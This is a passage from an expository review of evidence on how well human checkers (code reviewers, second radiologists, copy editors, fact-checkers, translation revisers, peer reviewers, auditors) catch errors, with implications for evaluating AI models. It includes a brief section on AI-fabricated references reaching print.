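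*A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) cites research in which 54% to 56% of reviews missed bugs. That figure would include a review that caught three bugs and missed a fourth, so it isn't a catch rate either. The paper also links more participation in reviews, and more experienced reviewers, to fewer defects after release.

That link may not hold up. In *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?*, Krutauz, Dey and colleagues (2020) reanalysed data from the software toolkit Qt that had produced a well-known result of this kind, and added data from Google Chrome. The apparent effect of review changed from release to release and with the other variables included. Statistical models without any measure of review predicted defects as well or better. Parts of the program that had contained many bugs before were likely to contain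 more, regardless of how much reviewers had discussed them.

This is a good reason to distrust claims that longer discussions prevent bugs. It is weak evidence on whether review itself prevents them, because Chrome requires a review of every change, so the comparison was between code with more review and code with less. Programmers may well discuss a change for longer because they already know it is risky.

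On balance, the title of Czerwonka and colleagues' paper is wrong if taken literally. Reviewers at Microsoft did find bugs, including in Bacchelli and Bird's sample, though most were small. But the records don't show what share of bugs reviewers caught, so they can't settle whether review finds enough to justify six hours a week. Counting comments also gives a stray space the same weight as a bug that deletes customer data. Programmers in a survey described in *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models in Fine-Grained Review Comment Classification* (2025) ranked comments about functional defects among the most useful and those about documentation and layout as less useful.

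### Which of the five kinds of error appear

The cleaning invoice illustrated five kinds of error, and review records are much better evidence for some than for others. They are the best evidence for errors that make later work harder, which include most evolvability defects. Errors that violate local practice are also easy to find, because reviewers often state the rule. One reviewer told an author that JGit's programmers don't put curly braces around single-line statements. The same code would have been fine in a project with a different rule.

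Reviewers report errors against the stated task less often, partly because the programmer's tests have already caught many of them. Reviewers also point out omissions, such as a missing test, an unfinished feature or a value that the program should have checked, but researchers often classify these under other headings. For example, the study of Android and the Java projects counted adding a missing test as an evolvability change, even if the test would have exposed a bug.

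Errors that conflict with facts outside the document are the hardest to identify, because a comment normally contains the request but not how the reviewer knew to make it. Suppose a programmer changes the late-fee function to return $25.00 instead of 25. The reviewer remembers from a meeting that another team's billing program accepts only whole numbers, and writes "please keep this an integer". A researcher would probably file the comment under data types, along with comments from reviewers who simply prefer integers.

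Some of these catches are never logged. Bacchelli and Bird report that reviewers talked to the author in person in 20% to 40% of cases, usually because they did not understand the change. If the author realises during such a conversation that the billing program would break, the log may contain only a new version of the code and an approval.

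## Second readings in radiology: what another radiologist changes

Audit files and code review logs show the errors a checker found, but few researchers had someone else repeat the check. Radiology makes this easier because hospitals keep the images. Another radiologist can read the same scan an hour or ten years later, and researchers can compare the two reports. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* (Brady, 2016) points out that most other medical specialties cannot revisit their decisions so easily.

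### Scoring a colleague's earlier report

When a patient comes back for another scan, the radiologist often looks at the earlier images too, and may form an opinion about the earlier report. The American College of Radiology (ACR) built its peer-review scheme, RADPEER, on this habit. The radiologist gives the earlier report a 1 for agreement, a 2 for an understandable miss, or a 3 for a mistake on something radiologists should get right most of the time. An added "a" means that the discrepancy is unlikely to matter clinically, and a "b" means that it probably does. ACR's *RADPEER User Instructions* give examples:

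| Score | Example |
|---|---|
| 2a | An old, healed fracture that shows in only one view |
| 2b | A subtle early lung cancer on a CT scan, noticed in retrospect |
| 3a | A 2 cm bone cyst on an MRI scan of the knee |
| 3b | A fold of skin mistaken for a collapsed lung in a newborn, who then gets a chest tube |

Radiologists who score each other's reports rarely disagree. O'Keeffe, Davis and Siminoski (2013), in *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program*, had ten radiologists at a Canadian outpatient practice score 1,705 earlier reports. The radiologists disagreed with 12 (0.7%). In six earlier studies, the disagreement rate was between 2.9% and 4.4%.

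Across these studies, 0.2% to 3.0% of reports had a "clinically significant" discrepancy, but the label is misleading. On the older scale that O'Keeffe and colleagues used, a high score meant the radiologist should have got the diagnosis right, whether or not the error mattered to the patient. They counted ten of their 12 disagreements as significant, and the 12 included an old spinal fracture and an unchanged calcified lesion.

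The review method also partly explains the low rates. Radiologists skip reviews when they are busy, and O'Keeffe and colleagues think they probably skip the most complex cases. One of the ten radiologists completed only 26% of the assigned reviews. In another study, some reports received a score of 1 despite written criticism that would have justified a 2. *Optimizing Professional Practice Evaluation to Enable a Nonpunitive Learning Health System Approach* links scoring to under-reporting, and notes that radiologists reported more errors after switching to peer learning, in which they discuss mistakes without grading each other. RADPEER QI, the planned successor to ACR's *RADPEER*, combines scoring with peer learning.

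Radiologists also disagree about how to score discrepancies. In *Interrater agreement in the evaluation of discrepant imaging findings* (2012), 21 specialists scored the same set of discrepancies. Their agreement was 0.11, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In 20 cases they disagreed about whether there was a discrepancy.

### Why the rates range from under 1% to over 30%

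Specialist centres often reread the scans of patients who come from other hospitals. *Second image interpretations change patient management* (Yee, 2018) reports on a meta-analysis of 12,676 such second opinions. The second radiologist disagreed with the first in 32.2% of cases, and the new reading changed the patient's management in 18.6%.

Other reviews give much lower figures. *CT in adults* (Wu, McInnes and colleagues, 2014) pooled 58 studies with 388,123 CT examinations and found discrepancies in 7.7%, including major ones in 2.4%. *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology, a systematic review* (Geijer and Geijer, 2018) covered 46 studies outside screening, in which rates of significant discrepancy ranged from 0.4% to 22%.

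| Type of second reading | Any disagreement | More serious disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Routine scoring (O’Keeffe and colleagues, with six earlier studies) | 0.7–4.4% | 0.2–3.0% scored as obvious errors |
| CT examinations, pooled (Wu and colleagues) | 7.7% | 2.4% major |
| Abdominal and pelvic CT after an injury (one study in Geijer and Geijer) | 30% | 2.3% changed care |
| Second opinions, pooled (Yee) | 32.2% | 18.6% changed management |

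Much of the variation comes from the choice of patients. A specialist centre sees complicated diseases, whereas many routine scans are normal. In Geijer and Geijer's review, specialists found significant errors in only 0.4% of emergency head CTs. Two Norwegian studies found important changes in 9% of chest CTs and 14% of abdominal CTs, but the first radiologist had chosen which scans to send for a second reading, probably the difficult ones.

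Second radiologists also disagree less often when they can see the first report. Wu and colleagues found major discrepancies in 12.1% of cases when the second radiologist could not see it and 2.0% when they could. Only five studies hid the report, so the higher figure is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 29.4%). A radiologist who has read a colleague's conclusion may repeat the colleague's mistake. But they may also accept a reasonable conclusion that they would not have reached themselves, so missed errors don't explain the whole gap.

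Finally, researchers differ in what they count as an important disagreement. In the study of injured patients, only about one disagreement in 13 changed a patient's care. *Emergency overreads change care for 92% of patients with discrepant outside reports*, in Radiology Business, describes a study of emergency transfers in which 12% of 5,834 second readings were discrepant, and care changed for nearly all of those patients. The two studies almost certainly counted different things as discrepancies.

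### Two readers for every mammogram

In breast screening, the second reading happens before the woman gets her result. BreastScreen Norway invites women aged 50 to 69 for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts, every two years. Two radiologists independently score each breast from 1 (normal) to 5 (high suspicion of cancer). If both give a 1, the result is negative. If either gives a 2 or higher, they discuss the images and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests, consulting a third radiologist if they can't agree. Some other programmes leave disagreements to a third reader or a panel, which is called arbitration.

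*Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* (Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues, 2022) analysed the results of 487,118 women. Screening found 3,024 cancers, and in 697 of these (23%) one of the two radiologists had scored the mammogram as normal.

Either reader could have missed the cancers in this 23%, so the figure doesn't show how many the second reader added. If both were equally likely to miss a cancer, a single reader would have missed about 349 of the cancers, or 11.5%. *Audit of screening-detected breast cancers with discordant interpretations on double-read screening mammography* (Batohi, Rahim and colleagues, 2013) reports which reader found the cancer when readers in London disagreed. They disagreed on 57 of 670 cancers, and the second reader found 69% of the 57, or about 39, so the second reading added about 6% of all the cancers.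 In the other 18 cases, the second reader overlooked a cancer that the first had seen.

These catches are unique only within one round of screening, and many of the cancers would have been found later, at the next screening or as a lump. In Norway, the invasive tumours that only one radiologist flagged had a median diameter of 11 mm, compared with 14 mm for the others, and fewer had spread to the lymph nodes. The calculation also assumes that radiologists read just as carefully when they read alone. Testing that assumption requires removing the second reader, as the Swedish MASAI trial did for most women in its AI group.

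Most disagreements turn out to be false alarms. The Norwegian radiologists disagreed about 35,818 women, or roughly 51 for each of the 697 cancers. In *Arbitration cancers*, Garnett (2011) counted 5,635 disagreements in Coventry that went to a third reader. The service recalled 1,519 of the women, and 128 had cancer. Arbitration spared the 4,116 women who were not recalled further tests.

But some of the women whom the Norwegian radiologists discussed and decided not to recall were later found to have cancer. Martiniussen and colleagues counted 911 interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a screening has found no cancer and before the next one is due. Of these, 117 were in this group of women, and screening two years later found cancer in another 277 of them. About 0.39% of the group had an interval cancer, compared with 0.17% of women whose mammograms both radiologists had scored as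 normal.

Not all of these 394 dismissals were mistakes. The researchers matched results by woman, not by breast, so the cancer may not have been in the spot the radiologists discussed. Some tumours may also have been too small to see at the time. The discussion also could not have caught most of the interval cancers, because neither radiologist had flagged anything in 735 of the 911 cases.

Arbitration works less well if the readers are not independent. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* suggests that second readers who can see the first reader's decision copy some of the recalls. Those cases never reach arbitration because the two readers appear to agree. Experiments in which radiologists are shown false AI suggestions test the same tendency to copy.

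### When two radiologists disagree, who is right?

A disagreement does not prove an error. Brady uses "error" only for cases where the radiologist should have reached the correct diagnosis, and prefers "discrepancy" for many other cases, where conscientious radiologists can reasonably differ. In one study Brady cites, three experienced radiologists reread 60 abdominal and pelvic CTs without seeing the original reports. They had major disagreements with 26% of their colleagues' reports and 32% of their own.

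Knowing the outcome also makes errors look more obvious than they were. Brady describes a study of mammograms taken before women were diagnosed with breast cancer. Reviewers who did not know about the diagnosis saw signs of cancer in 41% of the mammograms, while those who knew saw them in 75%. A count of "missed" cancers based on the informed reviews would be nearly twice as high.

A biopsy or an operation sometimes shows which reading was right. According to Yee, when the two readings differed in such cases, the second was the accurate one 90.5% of the time. If that held for every disagreement in the meta-analysis, 1,000 second opinions would improve 291 reports and make 31 worse, but cases with a confirmed diagnosis may not be typical. Geijer and Geijer point out that many other studies use the second reader's opinion as the standard of truth, so that reader's mistakes go undetected.

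Second readers also make mistakes. In a French study of 177 whole-body scans of injured patients, second readings revealed 157 injuries that the first reports had missed, but the second reader also missed injuries in 14 patients. An extra reader can also raise more false alarms. In a study of breast MRI, double reading raised sensitivity (the share of cancers found) from 80% to 91%, but lowered specificity (the share of healthy women correctly cleared) from 88% to 81%. This means false alarms rose from 120 to 190 for every 1,000 healthy women.

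Second readings also take a lot of working time. Geijer and Geijer cite a Norwegian estimate that rereading a third of all examinations took 20% to 25% of working hours at the institutions concerned. Geijer and Geijer would limit systematic double reading to high-risk types of examination and have the right specialist do more of the first readings.

### What radiologists get wrong

The most widely used classification of radiologists' errors comes from Kim and Mansfield (2014), in *Fool me twice*. They studied 656 examinations with delayed diagnoses from a US Army medical centre and identified 1,269 errors. Brady and *The ins and outs of errors in oncology imaging* list the shares:

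| What went wrong | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| The radiologist did not report a visible abnormality | 42% |
| The radiologist stopped searching after a first finding | 22% |
| The radiologist saw the abnormality but gave it the wrong cause | 9% |
| The abnormality was outside the area of interest | 7% |
| The radiologist relied uncritically on an earlier report | 6% |
| The radiologist did not consult earlier scans | 5% |
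| The radiologist lacked the necessary knowledge | 3% |
| The clinical history was wrong or incomplete | 2% |
| The scanning technique was at fault | 2% |
| The radiologist read too much into a finding | 1% |
| A correct report did not reach the treating doctor | 0.08% |

In about 71% of the errors, the radiologist failed to notice something visible. Some of the missed abnormalities were outside the area of interest, many of them on the first or last image of a series, where attention may lapse. Others were missed because the radiologist stopped searching too early. In one of Brady's examples, a radiologist reported that a kidney cancer had spread to the lungs but missed another tumour, in the pancreas, on the same CT.

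*Let us talk about mistakes* puts the most common error at 82%, apparently because it counts examinations instead of errors. The 82% and 42% figures are compatible, since 42% of 1,269 errors is about 533, which is 81% of 656 examinations.

Kim and Mansfield started from delayed diagnoses, so false alarms had little chance of entering their sample, and their 1% figure for reading too much into a finding is almost no guide to how common that error is. Other samples look quite different. The trade site AuntMinnie reports that in second opinions on body MRI scans, most errors were misinterpretations. Geijer and Geijer's review reports that in a study of injured patients transferred between hospitals, 70% of the discrepancies came from interpretation and 26% from perception.

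The errors also often persisted from one examination to the next. A radiologist who trusts the previous report can repeat its mistake, so a patient's reports from different radiologists over the years may not be independent checks.

The 2% for missing history is probably too low, because someone who reviews the images and the request form can't tell what the referring doctor forgot to write down. Still, the effect of history on ordinary X-rays may be modest. Brady cites an experiment in which five radiologists read the same X-rays twice, five months apart. They were right 77% of the time without clinical information and 80% with it.

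### Catches that do not come from reading the image

Some errors occur before the scan. A doctor may request a scan for the wrong patient, or of the left knee instead of the right. The radiographer may notice when the patient gives a different name or points to the other knee. Studies that compare two readings of an image leave these catches out, but hospital staff record some of them as near misses, incidents that could have harmed a patient but did not.

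Staff in Ireland reported 1,664 radiation safety incidents in radiology in 2025, including 855 near misses (Lynch, 2026, *Reviewing radiation protection across the health service*). The most common problem was poor referrals, in which doctors named the wrong patient, body part or procedure, left out relevant clinical information, or did not check whether the patient had already had the same examination elsewhere.

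Tarkiainen, Sneck and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Patient Safety Errors by Characterizing Incidents Reported by Medical Imaging Staff*, analysed 7,287 Finnish incident reports from 2007 to 2017. Radiographers filed 62.1% of them, and radiologists and other physicians filed 7.4%. A quarter of the reports described near misses. Of these near misses, 35%, or roughly 640, involved the wrong patient, study or procedure, while only 6% involved an error in the radiology report or diagnosis.

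England's health regulator, the Care Quality Commission (CQC), received 434 notifications of significant accidental or unintended exposures in diagnostic and interventional radiology in the year to March 2025, according to its *IR(ME)R annual report 2024/25* (2025). Incorrect referrals and mistakes in the checks before an exposure were persistent causes. In the previous year, 100 notifications began with an incorrect referral and 107 with a failure in those checks, according to CQC's *IR(ME)R annual report 2023/24*. These figures leave out errors that someone caught in time, because near misses fall below the reporting threshold.

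Ireland's 855 near misses and 1,664 incidents don't show what share of errors staff catch, because a radiographer who corrects the side on a request form may not think it worth reporting, and some scans of the wrong patient go unnoticed. *Interpreting Radiographs with Concurrently Obtained Patient Photographs* gives an idea of how many. An earlier search at a large academic institution had found at least 67 wrong-patient errors in 1.7 million examinations, or about one in 25,000. When a hospital began photographing patients along with their portable X-rays, staff noticed two such errors in fewer than 8,000 examinations. Two cases are too few to estimate a rate, but they suggest that ordinary records miss many of these errors.

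There is even less evidence on radiologists questioning a request or phoning the ward. Referral errors made up 3% of the Finnish near misses, but the figures don't show who noticed them or how. Tarkiainen and colleagues note that physicians are less inclined than nurses to report near misses, so calls that prevented an error are probably among the catches least often recorded.

Team meetings are also hard to assess. Radiologists, surgeons and other specialists discuss a patient together, and the radiologist may revise a report after hearing what the surgeon found. The closest evidence in Geijer and Geijer's review comes from a multidisciplinary cancer centre, where a specialist reread the scans of 136 patients with head and neck cancer. The interpretation changed in 41% of cases and the stage of the cancer in 34%, usually to a more advanced one. These figures measure the effect of the specialist's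 second reading, not of the discussion. In another study, groups of radiologists reviewed 11,222 randomly selected examinations together and decided that 2.7% of the reports should change. Neither study shows how many corrections came from something a surgeon or pathologist knew.

An image-classification test leaves out most of this because it only compares the model's label for each image with a known answer, such as cancer or no cancer. Suppose a radiographer X-rays the wrong man's chest. The model correctly labels the image as normal and gets full marks, but the hospital files the result under the name of a patient with pneumonia. As with the cleaning invoice, the model's answer fits the input but is wrong for the case. A test that supplies one image at a time also can't show whether a model would have checked last year's scan or the doctor's reason for ordering this one.

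Such image tests cover the largest group of errors in Kim and Mansfield's list, the visible abnormalities that a radiologist failed to report. If a biopsy or years of follow-up confirmed the test's answers, they are also a better standard than a colleague's opinion. A well-built image test is therefore more reliable evidence about these errors of perception than most of the discrepancy studies.

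## Editing and fact-checking: what is corrected and what reaches print

Publishers often keep both a writer's draft and the printed version, so researchers can see what changed, as they can with code. For news stories, researchers can also ask the people described, who know their own names, job titles and what they said. This is a more direct check on accuracy than a second editor's opinion.

### How editors and fact-checkers work

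Newspaper copy editors correct the language, check facts, flag possible legal problems and write headlines and captions, according to The Journalist's Resource. A newspaper stylebook in Poynter's *Copy Editing Protocols* (2018) tells copy editors to be sceptical, stand in for the reader, and read the whole story before calling the reporter with questions.

Netzwerk Recherche's *Fact-Checking*, the record of a 2010 conference, includes the rules for fact-checkers at the German weekly Der Spiegel. The checker underlines every verifiable statement, marks it as right, wrong or impossible to establish, and looks for better sources than the author's. The checker and the editor then agree on a final version, and the checker rereads it to see whether the editor made the corrections. Der Spiegel's staff told Columbia Journalism Review that checkers specialise by subject and the one for medical stories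 used to work as a doctor.

At The New Yorker, writers give their notebooks, recordings and sources' phone numbers to checkers, who call the sources. The checkers discuss the substance of a quotation without reading it out, so sources can correct facts without rewriting the interview.

A Der Spiegel fact-checker described a draft that called coffee the world's second-largest commodity market after oil. The author had taken the claim from a newspaper, and the magazine's archive held 29 articles that made the same claim without giving a source. United Nations trade figures for 2007 put raw coffee behind wheat, soya, wine, maize and chicken, although the published account that lists these five products ranks coffee fifth. Coffee came 18th in futures trading. The checker spent 20 minutes on the claim, and the sentence was cut from the article. A model evaluation with an answer key based on newspaper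 articles would have marked the claim as correct.

Few publications pay for this. In a 2006 survey of 259 German newsrooms, only six had a department that checked articles for accuracy.

### What they change

A student who examined one issue of Der Spiegel in 2008 counted 1,153 changes by the fact-checkers. Excluding spelling and style, they corrected 559 errors and 400 inaccuracies, which made up 83% of the total. The checkers rated over 85% of these as relevant, though they were judging their own work. The editors, who had less reason to favor the changes, rejected only one proposed change in eight.

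Copy editors at academic journals do a different job. Wates and Campbell (2007), in *Author's version vs. publisher's version*, compared accepted manuscripts of 189 articles with the published versions. The Scholarly Kitchen (2011) reports the breakdown:

| Type of change | Share of changes |
|---|---|
| Incorrect or missing references | 42.7% |
| Typing errors, grammar and style | 34.5% |
| Missing data | 13.6% |
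| Changes to the meaning of the text | 5.5% |

In an informal study by Blackwell, none of the editing changes materially altered an article's conclusions. Blackwell is a publisher and had an interest in showing that its editing was worth paying for, but two smaller comparisons of manuscripts with published articles also found mostly minor changes. In one of them, an author's manuscript lacked the conflict-of-interest statement, which matters more to readers than the minor changes.

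Newspaper editing is harder to classify. Editing Research summarises a study of 30 newspaper articles, which found that sub-editors (the British term for copy editors) added and replaced text more often than they deleted it, and that front-page stories received 28% of the changes. The researchers sorted changes into additions, deletions, moves and replacements, so a corrected surname and a livelier verb could both count as replacements. For *Trust Me, I'm a Sub-editor* (2018), Vandendaele watched sub-editors in three countries and concluded that they try to make an article appealing as well as correct and credible.

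None of these studies counted how many changes needed knowledge from outside the text. At Der Spiegel, the 83% is probably an upper limit, because a careful reader can notice some errors without looking anything up, such as two different ages for the same person. At the journals, most of the 34.5% for language and style needed only the text. Some reference errors can also be found from the text alone, such as a cited work missing from the list at the end, but finding a wrong page number requires opening the cited work.

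Names are one reason this is hard to automate. The Scholarly Kitchen's post on copy editing originally misspelled Ronald Reagan's surname as "Regan", and a reader pointed it out in the comments. A spelling checker might well accept "Regan", which is a real surname. Another reader noted that a Donald Regan had served as Reagan's chief of staff.

None of these counts has a category for legal risk or fairness, but one lawsuit changed how checkers work. In 1983, The New Yorker published two articles by Janet Malcolm about the psychoanalyst Jeffrey Masson, who sued, denying that he had made some of the remarks attributed to him. The case lasted until 1994, when a jury found for Malcolm. The magazine's checker had talked to Masson at length about biographical details. Checkers now compare quotations with the writer's notes and discuss them with the speaker, but at that time they did not routinely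 do either, so the formal check left out the statements most likely to end up in court.

### Revisers who miss errors or add them

In research on translation, an expert can compare the revised text with the original and count the errors that remain. From 2006, the European standard EN 15038 required a second translator, called a reviser, to correct the first one's draft. Mossop (2007) reviews the evidence in *Empirical studies of revision*, and much of it is discouraging.

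In one study, 14 professional translators revised the same translations twice, first with the original beside them and a few days later without it. In the English-to-French texts, when they worked without the original, they corrected 81 errors, missed 890 and introduced 89. They caught about 8% of the errors and left the texts with slightly more than before. With the original, they missed 727. If the number of errors to find was the same, they caught about a quarter, but they also introduced 113.

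A reviser who works without the source text may produce sentences that read well but are wrong. In another study, 52 translation students corrected machine translations. Those without the source text fixed almost 80% of the errors, but the ones they left would typically have seriously misled a reader. If the program had taken a noun for a verb, for example, students guessed what the author meant and often wrote something with a very different meaning. The translations came from the crude programs of the early 1990s. Mistakes in a current model's output are harder to see, so the source text is more important.

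Revisers can miss an answer that is in the text itself. Ten professionals had to decide how to translate one technical term, and nine got it wrong. They searched term banks and Google, but the term was a synonym for one used earlier in the same sentence. When the same ten revised a legal text, four made it worse. Tiredness probably contributed, since those who revised the legal text last did badly.

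Individual revisers also differ widely. Peter Arthern, who headed an English translation service for the European Communities, examined 200 decisions by each of twelve revisers, counting both the changes they made and the errors they overlooked. The best result was 179 good corrections with three errors left or introduced, and the worst was 83 good corrections with 108 errors. These results come from different years, but they correspond to catch rates of roughly 98% and 43%, so knowing only that a human reviewed a text doesn't establish how many of its errors were caught.

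### What people in the story say is wrong

Since 1936, researchers in the United States have sent newspaper articles to the people cited in them and asked them to point out errors. The largest of these surveys, Scott Maier's *Accuracy Matters* (2005), covered 4,800 articles in 14 American newspapers. Each story's main source received a copy and a questionnaire listing types of error, and rated each error from 1 (minor) to 7 (major). *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy* (Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl, 2012) repeated the survey with 1,000 articles from each country.

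In the United States, 3,287 sources (68%) replied, and they found at least one factual error in 48% of the stories. In Switzerland, half of the sources replied, and they found factual errors in 60% of stories. In Italy, the figure was 52%, but only 15% of sources replied, so this figure is weak evidence.

| Error reported by the source | US stories | Swiss stories |
|---|---|---|
| Misquotation | 21.0% | 26.5% |
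| Wrong headline | 14.7% | 26.6% |
| Wrong numbers | 12.9% | 12.4% |
| Misspelling | 10.0% | 12.9% |
| Wrong job title | 8.5% | 11.6% |
| Wrong name | 3.4% | 8.0% |
| Essential information missing | 27.9% | 34.5% |
| Story sensationalised | 18.3% | 21.0% |

The last two rows list what the researchers call subjective errors, where the facts may be right but the story misleads. Including these raises the share of American stories with an error to 61%, according to Porlezza and Russ-Mohl.

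Sources who found a mistake may have been more likely to reply. If the stories of those who did not reply had no factual errors, the share of stories with such errors would fall to 33% in the United States and 30% in Switzerland. The gap between the two countries could therefore come from who answered the survey. Even a third is a lot, given that at least two full-time editors traditionally read an American news story before publication.

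A more serious objection is that the sources may be wrong. For *Newspaper Errors*, Tillinghast asked reporters about the errors their sources had reported, and the reporters disputed most of them. Sources may regret a remark once they see it in print. American sources also rarely blamed themselves, naming misinformation from the source as a cause in 0.9% of the stories with errors and the reporter's lack of understanding in 25.9%. But in an Irish study cited by Porlezza and colleagues, researchers checked 54 newspaper items themselves and found errors in 29. The sample is small, but it suggests that sources do not greatly exaggerate.

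Most of the errors were small, and factual errors in the American survey had an average severity of 2.8. Many are also hard to catch at a desk, because an editor who was not at the interview can't tell that a quotation is wrong or that the reporter left out the most important thing the source said. The New Yorker telephones sources before publication and asks them some of the same questions.

To calculate a catch rate, researchers would need both a survey like these and a count of changes like the one at Der Spiegel, covering the same articles.

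### Why published corrections undercount errors

Newspapers correct few of the errors they print. In a follow-up study that Slate describes, Maier surveyed 3,600 sources for stories in ten newspapers. About 69% replied, and they identified 2,615 factual errors in 1,220 stories. The newspapers published corrections for 23 of those stories, or just under 2%, and none of the papers corrected more than 4.2% of its flawed stories.

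Only about one in ten sources told the newspaper about the error, Maier writes in Nieman Reports' *Let's Talk*. Many of the others thought it too trivial, while some expected a correction to achieve little or feared reprisals. According to The Wilson Quarterly, 130 sources asked for a correction and only four got one. Maier mentions in an essay on uncorrected errors that the Washington Post's ombudsman found a backlog of hundreds of correction requests, some of them years old.

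A count of corrections depends heavily on whether readers complain and whether the publication responds. *Beyond compliance* (2026) analysed 1,555 corrections by European fact-checking organisations that had signed a common code. An organisation with many corrections may make more mistakes than others or be more honest about them. The same problem affects research that uses corrections to judge the effects of cuts to copy desks, such as a study of outsourced copy editing described by the American Press Institute.

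In November 2015, a reader wrote to Der Spiegel listing errors, found with a simple Google search, in an article by Claas Relotius. The magazine's office forwarded the email to two senior editors the same day, but there is no sign that anyone answered. Three years later, the magazine admitted that Relotius had invented people and scenes in many articles. It set up a commission to find out how the articles had got past its editors and its very large checking department. A checker has little to compare a scene with when only the reporter claims to have witnessed it.

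### AI fabrications that reached print

Relotius set out to deceive, but a language model can invent a book or a court decision without anyone intending it. These inventions are usually much easier to check than a scene recorded only in a reporter's notebook.

In May 2025, the Chicago Sun-Times printed a summer reading list of 15 books, ten of which did not exist. The list attributed the invented books to real authors, including Isabel Allende. A freelance writer had used AI to compile the list for a supplement from King Features, a syndicate that sells material to newspapers, and he admitted that he had not checked the result. The Sun-Times said its editors had not reviewed the supplement. The paper had relied on the syndicate to edit it, and the syndicate had relied on the writer. Readers noticed the invented titles within two days. Anyone at either company could have caught the errors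 by searching for the books online.

The Australian government's employment department paid Deloitte about A$440,000 to review the system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. The published report cited works that do not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte was responsible for checking its work, and the department had accepted the report before publishing it. Chris Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed the problem when he saw a book attributed to a colleague that he had never heard of and whose title sounded implausible for someone in her field. His check was informal and depended on knowing her work. Deloitte issued a corrected version in October 2025, disclosed that it had used an OpenAI model, and agreed to refund part of its fee. The department said the recommendations had not changed.

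Opposing lawyers have a reason to check the citations in a court filing. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's lawyer used ChatGPT for research and submitted a brief citing decisions that did not exist. Federal rules require whoever signs a brief to make a reasonable inquiry first, but the second lawyer, who signed this one, trusted his colleague and did not read the cases. The airline's lawyers could not find the decisions and told the court. In June 2023, the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

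In all three cases, someone had a duty to check the text but relied on a person earlier in the process. The cases show how a formal check can fail, but not how often, because nobody counts the AI-assisted reports and briefs that were checked properly, or the false ones that nobody noticed. The known cases also overrepresent invented references, which a stranger can disprove in a minute. If a model misstates what a real book argues, the error may stay in print for years. Journalists get an error rate when they grade samples of AI answers about the news, but no editor has corrected those answers.

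GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection software, scanned all 4,841 papers accepted for the 2025 NeurIPS conference, a leading venue for AI research, and confirmed 100 invented references in 51 papers, about 1.1% of those accepted. Several reviewers had read each paper, and NeurIPS had instructed them to flag invented references. Because the scan covered only accepted papers, it doesn't show what share of invented references the reviewers caught. Experiments that plant errors in manuscripts can measure that share directly.

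## Experiments with planted errors

Records of corrections can't give a catch rate, because they leave out the errors nobody found. Researchers can instead plant a known number of errors in a realistic piece of work and give it to people who normally check such work. An assessor then compares the checkers' comments with the list of planted errors.

### Reviewers at a medical journal

Fiona Godlee and two colleagues ran a well-known experiment of this kind at the BMJ, a British medical journal, and published it in 1998. They inserted eight errors into a paper the journal was about to publish and sent it to 420 potential reviewers, of whom 221 replied. Smith (1997), in *Peer review*, an editorial in the same journal, reported that the median reviewer found two of the eight errors (25%). Nobody found more than five, and 16% found none.

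Godlee and colleagues tested whether reviewers would find more errors if they didn't know who had written the paper, or if they had to sign their reports. Neither made a significant difference. One group of reviewers didn't know they were in a study, and their results didn't differ significantly either. The low catch rate is therefore probably not due to reviewers taking less care because they knew it was a test.

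In *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues sent three papers to each of 607 BMJ reviewers. Every paper contained nine major and five minor errors of method. On average, the reviewers found 2.58 of the major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or between 29% and 33%.

Reviewers were best at noticing biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. Over 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper pointed it out, compared with under 40% of those who did not. Schroter and colleagues warn editors not to rely on reviewers to detect most major errors, especially those about the context of a study.

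These catch rates may understate the reviewers' ability to find errors. A reviewer who finds one fatal flaw and recommends rejection has little reason to list the other eight, and the journal can make the right decision without them. But the reviewers who did not recommend rejection found fewer errors, and their reports would have helped a bad paper get published.

Training helped reviewers a little. Some of Schroter and colleagues' reviewers attended a course, others received a self-study package, and a control group had no training. According to ASAPbio, both trained groups found significantly more major errors than the control group soon afterwards, but the benefit was no longer apparent six months later. The trained reviewers also became more likely to recommend rejection. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, a review of the evidence up to 2022, reports that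 trained reviewers found an average of 3.25 of the nine errors in a paper, and untrained reviewers found 2.7. Emails reminding reviewers to use a checklist made little or no difference to how completely papers reported their methods and results.

Journals usually ask more than one reviewer, but extra reviewers help less when some errors are harder to find than others, because they mostly find the same easy ones. If each of three reviewers independently has a 30% chance of finding any given error, together they will find 66% of the errors on average (1 − 0.7³). Suppose instead that each has a 70% chance of noticing each of three easy errors and a 10% chance of noticing each of six hard ones. A single reviewer still finds 30% of the errors on average (2.7 of nine), but three reviewers together find only about half (4.5 of nine). Schroter and colleagues' results look more like this second case,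 since biased randomisation was the error that reviewers noticed most often in all three papers.

### Customers and auditors

Some of the best experiments in accounting are the five that put false balances into confirmation letters. Customers in these experiments reported more overstatements than understatements. Caster and colleagues write that in the experiment Caster published in 1990, customers detected and reported only 47% of the errors.

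Suppose an auditor sends 100 letters, half with balances that are too high and half with balances too low. If customers report 30 of the high balances and 17 of the low ones, the overall catch rate is 47%, as in Caster's study. Overstatements then make up 64% of the errors the auditor hears about, but only 50% of the actual errors. Several studies of audit files have reported that errors in customers' balances tend to be overstatements. Caster and colleagues point out that this may be partly an artefact of using letters to find errors.

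The experiments also can't distinguish customers who overlooked an error from customers who noticed one in their favour and kept quiet. In both cases the auditor doesn't hear about the error. A clearer letter might help customers who are careless, but the auditor would need another source of evidence to find errors that customers prefer not to report.

In an audit, a senior reviews the working papers of junior staff, and a manager reviews them again. Owhoso and colleagues gave seniors and managers who specialised in banking or healthcare a case with planted errors. Within their own industry, seniors found more of the mechanical errors, such as a wrong total, and managers found more of the conceptual ones, such as an unsound conclusion. This suggests that a firm that dropped either review would miss some errors that it now catches. Outside their own industry, both groups did poorly. In a similar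 experiment, Wright and Wright planted four material errors in a case about a retail company, and auditors who specialised in retail were better at identifying them.

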